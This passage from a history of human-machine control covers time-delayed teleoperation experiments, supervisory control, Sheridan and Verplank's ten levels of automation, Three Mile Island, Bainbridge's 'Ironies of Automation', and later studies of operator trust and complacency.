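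All three students moved and waited without being told to. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, and the ratio was within 10% of that figure in four of the six versions. Black calls the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have produced a different factor. The average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell's rule implies. The delay also made the students less consistent. Relative to the average, the spread of their total times was 40% greater in the easy versions and 50% greater in the precise ones.

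To see where the time went, Black divided each trial into getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. With the delay, positioning took a larger share of the time and transporting a smaller share. The students could carry an object most of the way in one or two large moves, but lining it up required many small moves, each followed by a wait.

The delay also made it harder to judge depth on the television screen. Without the delay, the students moved the object quickly back and forth around the target until it looked right. They could not do this when every movement appeared 3.5 seconds late, so they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it.

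Even while they waited, the operators' hands drifted, and breathing alone could move the master arm enough to spoil a careful alignment. Sometimes they unknowingly pressed the jaws so hard against the table that the arm could only move upwards. Without force feedback, they could waste several moves and waits before they noticed. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm during a wait and some way of showing the operator how hard the arm was pressing.

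Hole size had little effect on positioning the plate without the delay, but a clear effect with it. Black took this as a sign that delay magnifies small differences in precision. In the peg task, however, hole size had a clear effect without the delay and only a doubtful one with it. The three students had responded differently to the change in hole size, and with so few people this was enough to obscure the result.

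### Why delayed force feedback is unstable

Ferrell demonstrated in 1966 that force feedback can make a delayed manipulator unstable. Black switched off the force feedback to avoid this problem, but then complained about its absence.

When the remote arm touches a wall and there is no delay, the operator feels the contact immediately and stops pushing. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, the operator feels nothing at first and keeps pushing. When the force arrives, it shoves the master arm backwards, and the remote arm copies this movement and leaves the wall. The force on the operator's hand then disappears, again too late, and the hand moves forward, driving the remote arm into the wall again.

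A simplified model shows when these swings grow. Let *x* be the arm's displacement from a steady light contact, and suppose the returning force moves the hand in the opposite direction by *K* times that displacement. Then

*x*(*t*) = −*K* *x*(*t* − *D*).

If *K* is 0.8, an initial displacement of 1 becomes −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51, and dies away. If *K* is 1.2, it becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps growing. The arm swings back and forth once every 2*D*, which is seven seconds with Black's delay. Hard surfaces are especially troublesome because they return a large force for a small displacement, which makes *K* large. In a real arm, friction and the operator's grip also affect the swings. Engineers can reduce the swings by adding damping or weakening the force, but the operator then feels less of what the arm is touching.

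Operators can cope with a delayed picture more easily than with delayed force feedback, because they can wait for the picture to update before acting, but the force moves their hand whether they want it to or not. Black therefore suggested showing the force on a display.

Even without force feedback, operators can make a delayed system unstable if they don't stop and wait. McCandlish saw this once in a simulation, when an inexperienced person tried to steer a heavy block with a 3.2-second delay.

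### Shorter delays and remote surgery

Operators can keep moving if the delay is short enough. Two of McCandlish's operators couldn't detect a delay of 0.27 seconds and refused to believe it existed. The fingers in his simulation moved at no more than 0.23 inches a second, so they travelled only about 0.06 inches before the operator saw the movement. At ten times that speed, they would have travelled more than half an inch.

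Surgeons need to work quickly and precisely, with little room for error. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and his colleagues, working from New York, used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The delay between a surgeon's movement and the picture of its result averaged 155 milliseconds. In earlier tests with artificial delays, the team had found that surgeons considered delays of up to about 330 milliseconds safe.

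Xu and colleagues later had people perform surgical exercises on a simulator with delays of up to one second. Their 2014 article judged delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 milliseconds suitable. Delays of 400 to 500 milliseconds might be acceptable but were tiring, and surgery was quite difficult at 800 milliseconds or more. These limits come from simulator performance and from what surgeons thought was safe, so they don't show how long a delay must be to harm patients. They do suggest that a surgeon on Earth could not operate in the usual way on a patient on the Moon.

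### Giving the remote machine short periods of autonomy

Ferrell's rule suggests that operators could finish a long task faster if each delay were shorter or if they had to wait fewer times. Nobody can shorten the delay to the Moon by much, so the number of waits has to fall. An operator who lines up a peg by hand may have to wait for a dozen pictures from the remote site. A computer beside the arm could read touch sensors and correct the peg's position immediately, because its signals would travel only a few metres. The operator would then need to send only one command, "put the peg in the hole", and wait once for the result.

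Ferrell and Sheridan described this arrangement in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1967 and called it "supervisory control". Supervisory control of manipulators began as a way to deal with transmission delay, not to remove the operator.

McCandlish, also at MIT, tested the idea on a PDP-1 computer. Its screen showed a block, a pair of fingers and a hole in the ground. The operator turned two knobs to set the speed of the fingers, picked up the block and lowered it into the hole. The operator could also press a switch to start any of three automatic routines, which McCandlish had written for the parts that required most precision:

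- Centre the fingers on the block, grasp it and lift it.
- Lower the block and search for the hole.
- Lower the block to the ground and release it.

McCandlish first measured performance without the routines. He and two other operators completed the task in an average of about 85 seconds with no delay, 122 with a delay of 3.2 seconds, 180 with 8 seconds, and 259 with 12.8 seconds. Each extra second of delay added 12 to 17 seconds to the completion time, as Ferrell's rule would predict if the operators waited 12 to 17 times per run. The longest delay made the task so hard that visitors applauded one operator when he finished a run.

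Two operators then used the routines. The table gives their averages.

| Operator and delay | Commands by hand | Commands with all routines | Seconds by hand | Seconds with all routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., no delay | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 | 140 |
| K.C., no delay | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 | 129 |
| D.B., 12.8 s | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 | 207 |
| K.C., 12.8 s | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 | 286 |

With the long delay, the routines reduced the number of commands by about a third for both operators but did not clearly save time. K.C. became slower. D.B. took about as long as in a set of manual runs from the same stage of the experiment, although he had needed 260 seconds in an earlier set. Without a delay, the routines made both operators much slower, which irritated them.

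McCandlish had expected the routines to remove many of the waits, but the operators kept waiting because they wanted an occasional picture while a routine was running, to make sure it was doing what they intended. When the delay was long, they found the task much easier with the routines and seemed less strained. D.B. objected when he had to go back to working by hand.

The experiment was a poor test of speed. McCandlish had told the operators to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry. His routines also stopped all motion before they began, and a heavy block could drift far out of position in the meantime. A better routine might have saved time. Even so, the results show that automating part of a remote task can reduce the operator's effort without making the task faster.

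McCandlish also tested whether operators needed a continuous picture, since a link to a distant machine might not be able to carry one. He showed them the scene for 0.6 seconds about every four seconds. His conclusion that this did not seem to impair their performance holds for the number of commands, which barely changed when the block was light. But the average time rose from 61 to 80 seconds without a delay, and from 90 to 114 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds.

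Another way to deal with delay was to improve what the operator saw. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed a "predictor" display for submersibles that could send only slow, intermittent pictures. A computer estimates where the vehicle will go and draws the prediction over the latest picture, so the operator can steer by the prediction instead of waiting. In simulations, people using the display controlled the vehicle well in conditions that made control practically impossible without it. The display keeps the operator in manual control, but it relies on a good model of how the vehicle moves. It helps less when a manipulator arm has to touch something whose position or stiffness is unknown.

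### SUPERMAN

In the late 1970s, Thurston Brooks and Sheridan built SUPERMAN, a supervisory system that combined a modified E-2 arm with a small computer. The operator could teach it tasks by demonstrating them and by entering commands on special buttons.

To teach the computer to remove a nut, for example, the operator showed it how to grasp the nut, turn it and pull back gently. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the computer repeated the turn until the nut pulled free. The operator could then choose another nut, line up the hand and press a button, and the computer would adjust the movements to the new position and remove the nut.

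Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared this system with four kinds of manual control. The operator could move each joint at a set speed with switches, vary the speed with a joystick, or use the master-slave arm with or without force feedback. The six tasks were fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 objects into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging soil with a shovel. A full set of trials would have required 1,120 runs, but Brooks and Sheridan needed only 680 because the computer always took the same time on some parts of the work.

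They measured the operator's time and the computer's time separately:

task time = time for the person to set up the task + time for the computer to carry it out.

Only the first part depended on the kind of manual control, since the operator still had to bring the hand to the nut. Supervisory control helped most with fetching and returning the tool, because the rack never moved and the operator only had to press a button.

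Overall, supervisory control was faster than switches, the joystick and the master-slave arm without force feedback. The master-slave arm with force feedback was slightly faster still, but operators made more errors with it. Brooks and Sheridan attributed the difference in speed partly to the operators' smooth, adaptive movements, which the computer could not match, and partly to the time the computer spent on calculations. Beginners gained more from supervisory control than trained operators did.

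Supervisory control produced fewer errors than manual control in every comparison, but it also introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm delivered the object to the wrong bucket.

The operators complained of boredom and fatigue during the manual runs, so they rested between runs. Brooks and Sheridan realised afterwards that they had done the supervisory runs back to back with no complaints. They suggested that supervisory control might have a larger advantage during long periods of work, though they had not tested this.

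The evaluation was small, and its most experienced operator was Brooks himself, with over 200 hours of practice. It also included no transmission delay, the original reason for supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan expected the advantage to grow with delay, which is plausible because most manual methods would need many more waits and force feedback could become unstable. But McCandlish had tested a long delay and found no clear time saving. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that supervisory control reduces effort, but the claim that it also saves time over a delayed link rested more on Ferrell's rule than on direct measurement.

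### Ten levels of automation

Once a computer can do part of a task, designers have to decide how much it may do without a person's approval. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators set out ten ways a person and a computer might divide a single decision. The right-hand column shows what the person can still veto.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still veto |
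|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out what the person has fully worked out and handed over | Everything, since the person makes the whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Any or all of the options |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | The suggestion, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The selected action, by not doing it |
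| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The action, by withholding approval |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The action, but only by stepping in before it starts |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Nothing in advance, though the person can respond to the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Nothing in advance, and the person must ask in order to respond |
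| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know | Nothing in advance, and perhaps nothing afterwards |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report it | Nothing, including whether the job should be done |

The most important change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person cannot object beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells them afterwards.

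One machine can be at several levels at once, because it makes many decisions. McCandlish's operators decided when to grasp the block, which is level 1. The routine then decided which way to move the fingers without needing the operator's approval, which is closer to the upper levels, although the operator could switch it off at any time. Later researchers revised the scale and disagreed about how useful it was.

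Delay makes level 6 harder to achieve, because the computer's warning has to reach the person and the veto has to travel back. If that round trip takes 6 seconds and the person needs 5 seconds to notice the warning, understand it, choose and act, the computer must wait at least 11 seconds before it proceeds. When a remote arm is about to drop something, that is too long, and only the computer beside the arm can react in time.

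## Control rooms and the ironies of automation, 1975 to 1983

While the operators of MIT's experimental arms gave a computer one short task at a time, operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations were handing over whole processes. An operator who runs a process by hand reads temperatures, pressures and flows, and adjusts valves to keep them at the right levels. By the late 1970s, automatic controllers and computers did much of this work. They might handle normal running and shutdown, for example, and leave start-up and abnormal conditions to the operators, who monitored the process the rest of the time.

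Engineers knew that these systems still needed people. Bibby and colleagues pointed out in 1975 that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. It was less clear how much someone who had mostly been watching could help in an emergency.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania caused the pressure in a reactor's cooling system to rise. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

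The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed other indications that it was open.

They also misread the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the cooling system. The leak was at the top of this tank, so water rose in the tank while the system was losing it. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. For long periods, water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would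 not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The company that designed the control room had recognised this danger but never solved it. Several instruments went off their scales, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell far behind events and then jammed. Alarms were also lit during normal work, and a shift supervisor told the Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52.

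A relief valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

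The Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It considered such an accident "eventually inevitable".

The operators cut the flow from the automatic pumps because they were following a rule about the pressurizer level, and an automatic controller programmed with that rule would have cut it too. So although the pumps worked correctly until people intervened, the accident does not show that the plant would have been safer without operators. The crew were alert and noticed plenty of warnings, but they could not work out what was happening. The accident is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of understanding a fault than about that of staying alert.

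### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, used the accident to illustrate the difference between three kinds of behaviour. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he showed how reading one flowmeter can require all three.

Skill-based behaviour consists of smooth, practised movements that need little conscious attention, such as when an operator continuously adjusts a valve to keep the needle at a set point. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. For example, if the valve is closed but the meter still shows some flow, the rule might be to recalibrate the meter.

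Suppose the operator recalibrates the flow meter and it still shows flow. There may be no rule for this, so the operator has to think about how the pipes and valves work and what could cause the reading, such as a leak. Rasmussen calls this knowledge-based behaviour, in which the person uses a mental model of the system to explain what is happening and predict the effects of possible actions.

At Three Mile Island, the operators kept looking for a procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for their situation. Rasmussen quotes one of them, Faust, who told Congress that they were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by". Another, Frederick, explained that he had interpreted the pressurizer gauge according to the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated.

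Knowledge-based reasoning is hard because people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. They have to work through a network of causes one link at a time, and they seldom go back to try another line of reasoning. They also have to realise that their usual interpretation of an instrument no longer applies.

Automation makes this kind of reasoning a larger part of the operator's job because it leaves the operator to deal with the rare, unforeseen faults. The operator may have had little recent practice at reasoning about the plant.

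Rasmussen's scheme classifies behaviour, and he admits that the boundary between skills and rules is not sharp. He also notes that experiments are most feasible for skill- and rule-based behaviour. Researchers therefore had the least experimental evidence on knowledge-based behaviour, which matters most in an unfamiliar accident.

### Wiener and Curry's questions about the flight deck

Pilots were going through a similar change. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, wrote that the question had shifted from whether a machine could perform a cockpit function to whether it should. They suspected that automation might already have gone too far.

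Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, were not opposed to automation. They wrote that a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground had dramatically reduced collisions with terrain, despite its frequent false alarms. They also saw large savings in fuel. According to an analysis they cited, one major US airline could have raised its profits by 23% by using 3% less fuel.

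But automation could also help cause the errors it was meant to prevent. Some twin-engine propeller aircraft have an "autofeather" device. If an engine loses power on take-off, the device turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag, so that the crew do not have to act quickly and risk shutting down the wrong engine. In March 1979, a broken hose triggered the device on the right engine of a Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, although that engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

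Wiener and Curry distinguished between automating control, which leaves a person monitoring the machine, and automating monitoring, in which the machine monitors the person. Designers can do either without the other. Warning systems automate monitoring, and the number of warnings and alerts had grown from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747.

Many of the questions they raised had no good answers in 1980:

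- Do people detect failures better when they are controlling a system or when they are watching it?
- Do they need time to warm up when they take over?
- How quickly do manual skills fade, and how much practice prevents it?
- Does complex monitoring get worse over time, as simple vigilance tasks do?
- Why do people ignore alarms, and when do they start to rely on them instead of checking for themselves?
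- How does automation affect job satisfaction and professional pride?

The question about complex monitoring arose because pilots often have to reason about what they see. If an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flies at 200 miles an hour and burns 100 gallons an hour, it needs 50 gallons. A pilot can easily read a gauge that shows 40 gallons, but has to do the calculation to recognize the shortage.

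Wiener and Curry also suggested that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous. People expect unreliable equipment to fail and become good at handling the failures, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between may seem reliable enough to trust but still fail often enough to cause accidents. Wiener and Curry had no experiment to support this hypothesis.

They were similarly careful about the loss of flying skill. They knew of no accident report that had cited it as a contributing factor, but people who trained pilots had noticed it, and many crew members regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, reports on a NASA and industry workshop where participants also discussed what to automate and drew up another list of research questions.

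### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process operators, brought these concerns together in her five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process can leave the operator with a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

When her paper appeared, some people wanted to remove operators altogether. In *Ironies of Automation* (2018), a review that borrows her title, Barry Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators had called for this after Three Mile Island. Strauch was an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board.

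Bainbridge began with designers who consider people unreliable and try to eliminate them from the system. When these designers cannot work out how to automate a task, they still leave it to the operator. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for performing them. This premise follows from how the designers divide the work, so it needs no psychological evidence, but it applies only to designers who work this way.

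An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, making the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, especially the sense of how large a correction to make and when to make it. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner. The plant is also probably behaving abnormally when the operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual. If the output swings, the operator may not know whether the plant is faulty or the correction was a bad one.

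The claim that skill fades without practice is empirical, but the studies Bainbridge cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not measure how much skill experts lose. Researchers later measured this loss in pilots. The claim that take-overs tend to come at difficult moments follows from the design, because people who take over only when the machine cannot handle the conditions will rarely take over in easy ones.

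**Unpractised knowledge.** To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator needs to know how the process works. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, that they struggle to recall it if they rarely use it, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience. Her argument is also empirical, and psychologists had good evidence that practice helps memory. It is harder to establish how much an operator has to know to handle a particular fault.

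People who control a process keep in mind what they have just done, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do next, as well as the latest readings. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to build up this picture of its current state and must act on very little information. The Fitts report had made much the same point about air traffic controllers in 1951. The claim is empirical, and good displays might shorten the preparation. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for a slower or worse response to a failure after a period of automatic control.

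**Monitoring for rare faults.** Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that it was "humanly impossible" for operators to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so automatic alarms would have to do it. She added that making operators keep a log would not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

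This overstates the evidence. Mackworth's volunteers kept detecting many of the signals, so his experiments support only the weaker conclusion that people will miss some rare faults. That is still reason enough not to rely on a person alone in a nuclear power station.

If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more variables into account. Bainbridge concluded that an operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly. For example, if a computer adjusted 50 valves ten times a second, a person who needed two seconds to check one adjustment could check only one in every thousand.

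The operator can still judge whether the computer's results seem acceptable. But Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She asked whose decision should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree, if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

This premise follows from the design, but it applies to fewer systems than her wording suggests. Engineers often automate tedious work that people can do well, either to save money or to relieve them of it. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. A pilot can see from an altimeter that the aircraft has left its assigned altitude without repeating the autopilot's calculations. The problem is severe where the effects of a bad decision appear only when it is too late, or where the result is as hard to judge as the decision.

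Bainbridge also wrote that monitoring was boring for operators but carried great responsibility, and that it gave them no chance to develop the abilities this responsibility required. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### The remedies and their limits

Bainbridge did not propose giving up automation. She discussed several ways to make the operator's job more manageable, and found a difficulty with each.

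She recommended alarms for unlikely events that someone has to notice quickly, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". But large numbers of flashing lights confuse people, as they had at Three Mile Island, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. She also considered displays that show the operator the correct value of each variable at every stage of a process. The operator would have little reason to watch them if the computer almost never failed, and a computer that has the correct values could do the monitoring itself.

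Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A total breakdown is easy to recognise, but an automatic controller can hide a gradual fault by continually correcting for it. She therefore wanted the automation to also watch for unusual changes. If operators are to check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

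Strauch describes a case from 1985 in which automation hid a fault in this way. A Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco, when one of its four engines lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to one side, and the autopilot kept the aircraft on course by correcting more and more strongly. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive. The pilots regained control and landed the damaged aircraft safely. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the instruments properly, but the autopilot's corrections had also hidden the effect of the lost thrust.

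Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on simulators where that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. She also found it ironic that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they got the least practice at work.

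Automatic shutdown is the simplest answer if stopping the process is cheap and safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, people may have time to work out what is wrong. Faults that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process. When faults develop at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with a few heavily practised actions.

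Operators may still have work to do after a shutdown. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling.

Since rare signals are easy to miss, some people had suggested adding artificial ones to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

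### Does active control help people notice faults?

If Bainbridge was right that controlling a process gives people knowledge that monitoring does not, they should also notice some faults sooner when they are in control. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with 18 people and a pursuit display, on which a cursor has to follow a moving target. They either controlled the system or monitored it, and had to detect changes in how it responded to commands.

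In a related experiment with 16 people, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, used sudden changes in the "order" of control. In a first-order system, the position of the control stick sets the cursor's speed. In a second-order system, it sets the acceleration. With *x* as the cursor's position and *u* as the position of the stick, in convenient units,

first order: d*x*/d*t* = *u*

second order: d²*x*/d*t*² = *u*.

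If the operator holds the stick at 1 for two seconds, the cursor moves two units in both systems. When the operator then returns the stick to the centre, the first-order cursor stops, while the second-order cursor keeps moving at two units a second. An operator who expected it to stop has immediate evidence that something has changed. Someone watching an autopilot sees the same movement but may not know what command produced it.

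In the 1982 experiment, people detected changes faster and more accurately when they controlled the system than when they monitored it. Those who had practised controlling the system were also better at monitoring it later, but practice at monitoring did not help people who later took control. Kessel and Wickens concluded that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from those without it.

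This supports Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never run a process by hand. It does not show how long the benefit of manual experience lasts, and a laboratory display is much simpler than a plant.

Ephrath and Young (1981) reported mixed results in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*. According to Bainbridge's summary, people performed better under manual control when they managed a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

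The likely explanation is that manual control lets people compare what they did with how the system responded, but also takes up attention. On a simple display, there is little else to attend to, so the extra information is a clear advantage. In a cockpit, a pilot also has to navigate and watch many instruments, so an autopilot can free enough attention to make up for the lost information.

The type of fault should matter too. Kessel and Wickens changed how the system responded to commands, which a person at the controls is well placed to notice. Steering by hand would not help a pilot notice a fuel leak in the same way.

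In earlier simulator experiments, however, Ephrath and Curry found that the time people took to detect a failure did not rise steadily with workload. They concluded that the person's role had an effect separate from that of workload.

Other studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that the effect of automation depends on the work it leaves to people. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply in emergencies with the aircraft itself. Presumably the autopilot was handling the outside conditions, while in an aircraft emergency it gave the pilots time to think. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

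Bainbridge concluded that computer assistance was probably most useful when workload was high, so her argument does not imply that people should do as much as possible by hand.

### Safer industries and unresolved ironies

Automation has spread greatly since 1983, and the industries that adopted it have become safer. One might expect more accidents if automation made operators so ineffective. Strauch reports that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge's paper appeared. When he wrote his review, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013, and accidents at refineries and nuclear power stations had also become less frequent.

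Automation can make a system safer overall while making people worse at taking over. Suppose crews without automation face 100 dangerous situations in every million flights and mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. Automation then prevents 90 of these situations, but the crews are out of practice and mishandle 20% of the remaining ten. Accidents fall from five to two per million flights, although crews are four times as likely to mishandle the situations they face.

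These numbers are invented, and accident rates alone cannot show whether crews have become worse in this way. The safety record does refute the idea that more automation generally means more accidents. Bainbridge instead argued that automation can leave problems with the operator's role unsolved or even expand them, which may be true of a system that is safer than its predecessor.

The fall in accidents also has many possible causes. Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and systems that warn pilots about terrain, weather and other aircraft. These warning systems monitor a situation for people, much as the Fitts report had recommended.

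Strauch matches several later accidents to Bainbridge's ironies. In 2006, two senior officers on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* entered unsuitable settings into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander from side to side. They then left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the turns became larger, he switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

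Bainbridge had predicted that an operator who took over might set a process swinging. The second mate, however, lacked information about the state of the system and had not necessarily lost skill. Investigators also blamed the officers' settings and inadequate training.

An oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded in the control centre in Canada almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators thought a harmless break in the flow of oil had set them off. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out of the pipe, and over 800,000 gallons escaped. The operators had called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge will not be able to take over either.

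These cases show that the failures she described happen, but not how often. Investigators write long reports about interventions that fail, while many successful ones are barely recorded. Strauch also chose the accidents with her argument in mind and had helped investigate some of them.

He concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and may stay that way. As long as nobody can guarantee that a system will never behave unexpectedly, regulators and the public will probably want a person available to intervene, and that person will face the difficulties she described. Researchers now know more about which designs confuse operators, and companies can use routine data from aircraft and ships to find problems before they cause an accident.

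Training has not kept up with the functions that designers continue to add, and companies have little financial reason to provide more training than regulators require. The FAA reported in 2013 that pilots often taught themselves to use automation during ordinary flights. Strauch also found no industry-wide standard for how much operators should practise manual control, 35 years after Bainbridge suggested that they do a little in every shift.

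## Experiments on trust, complacency and automation bias, 1990 to 2010

In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked why people ignore alarms and when they stop checking for themselves. From about 1990, psychologists tested such questions in simulated plants and cockpits, using machines that failed when the experimenter chose. This let them count how many failures people caught, which is rarely possible in a real control room.

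Much of this work concerns automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of other available evidence.

### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated juice pasteurisation plant to study how operators choose between automatic and manual control. Operators had to heat as much juice as they could to a temperature that would kill bacteria without spoiling the juice. They could run each of three controllers by hand or leave it on automatic, and the experimenters introduced faults. The operators rated how much they trusted the automatic controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control.

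*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators generally used an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and worked by hand when their self-confidence was greater. Lee and Moray (1994) combined ratings of trust and self-confidence with each operator's general preference for manual or automatic control. Their statistical model explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

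An operator may leave the automation on without thinking highly of it. If operators lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge feared, they may also lose confidence in themselves, use the automation more and practise even less.

Using a similar plant, Bonnie Muir and Moray found in 1996 that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if the plant's output did not suffer. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Muir and Moray also concluded that trust rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates, dependability predicted trust better than faith did (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021).

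In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that affects reliance. They want designers to aim for "appropriate" trust, which matches what the machine can do, and this may require lowering people's trust.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America wanted to know how well people monitor automation when they also have other work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each person kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and supervised a computer that watched four gauges.

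Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer detected most of them, turned on a red light and corrected each one within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key.

For half the volunteers, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both halves were left with the same average number of malfunctions to catch, about four and a half per block.

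The volunteers whose computer varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability detected far fewer. When the computer stopped detecting malfunctions altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

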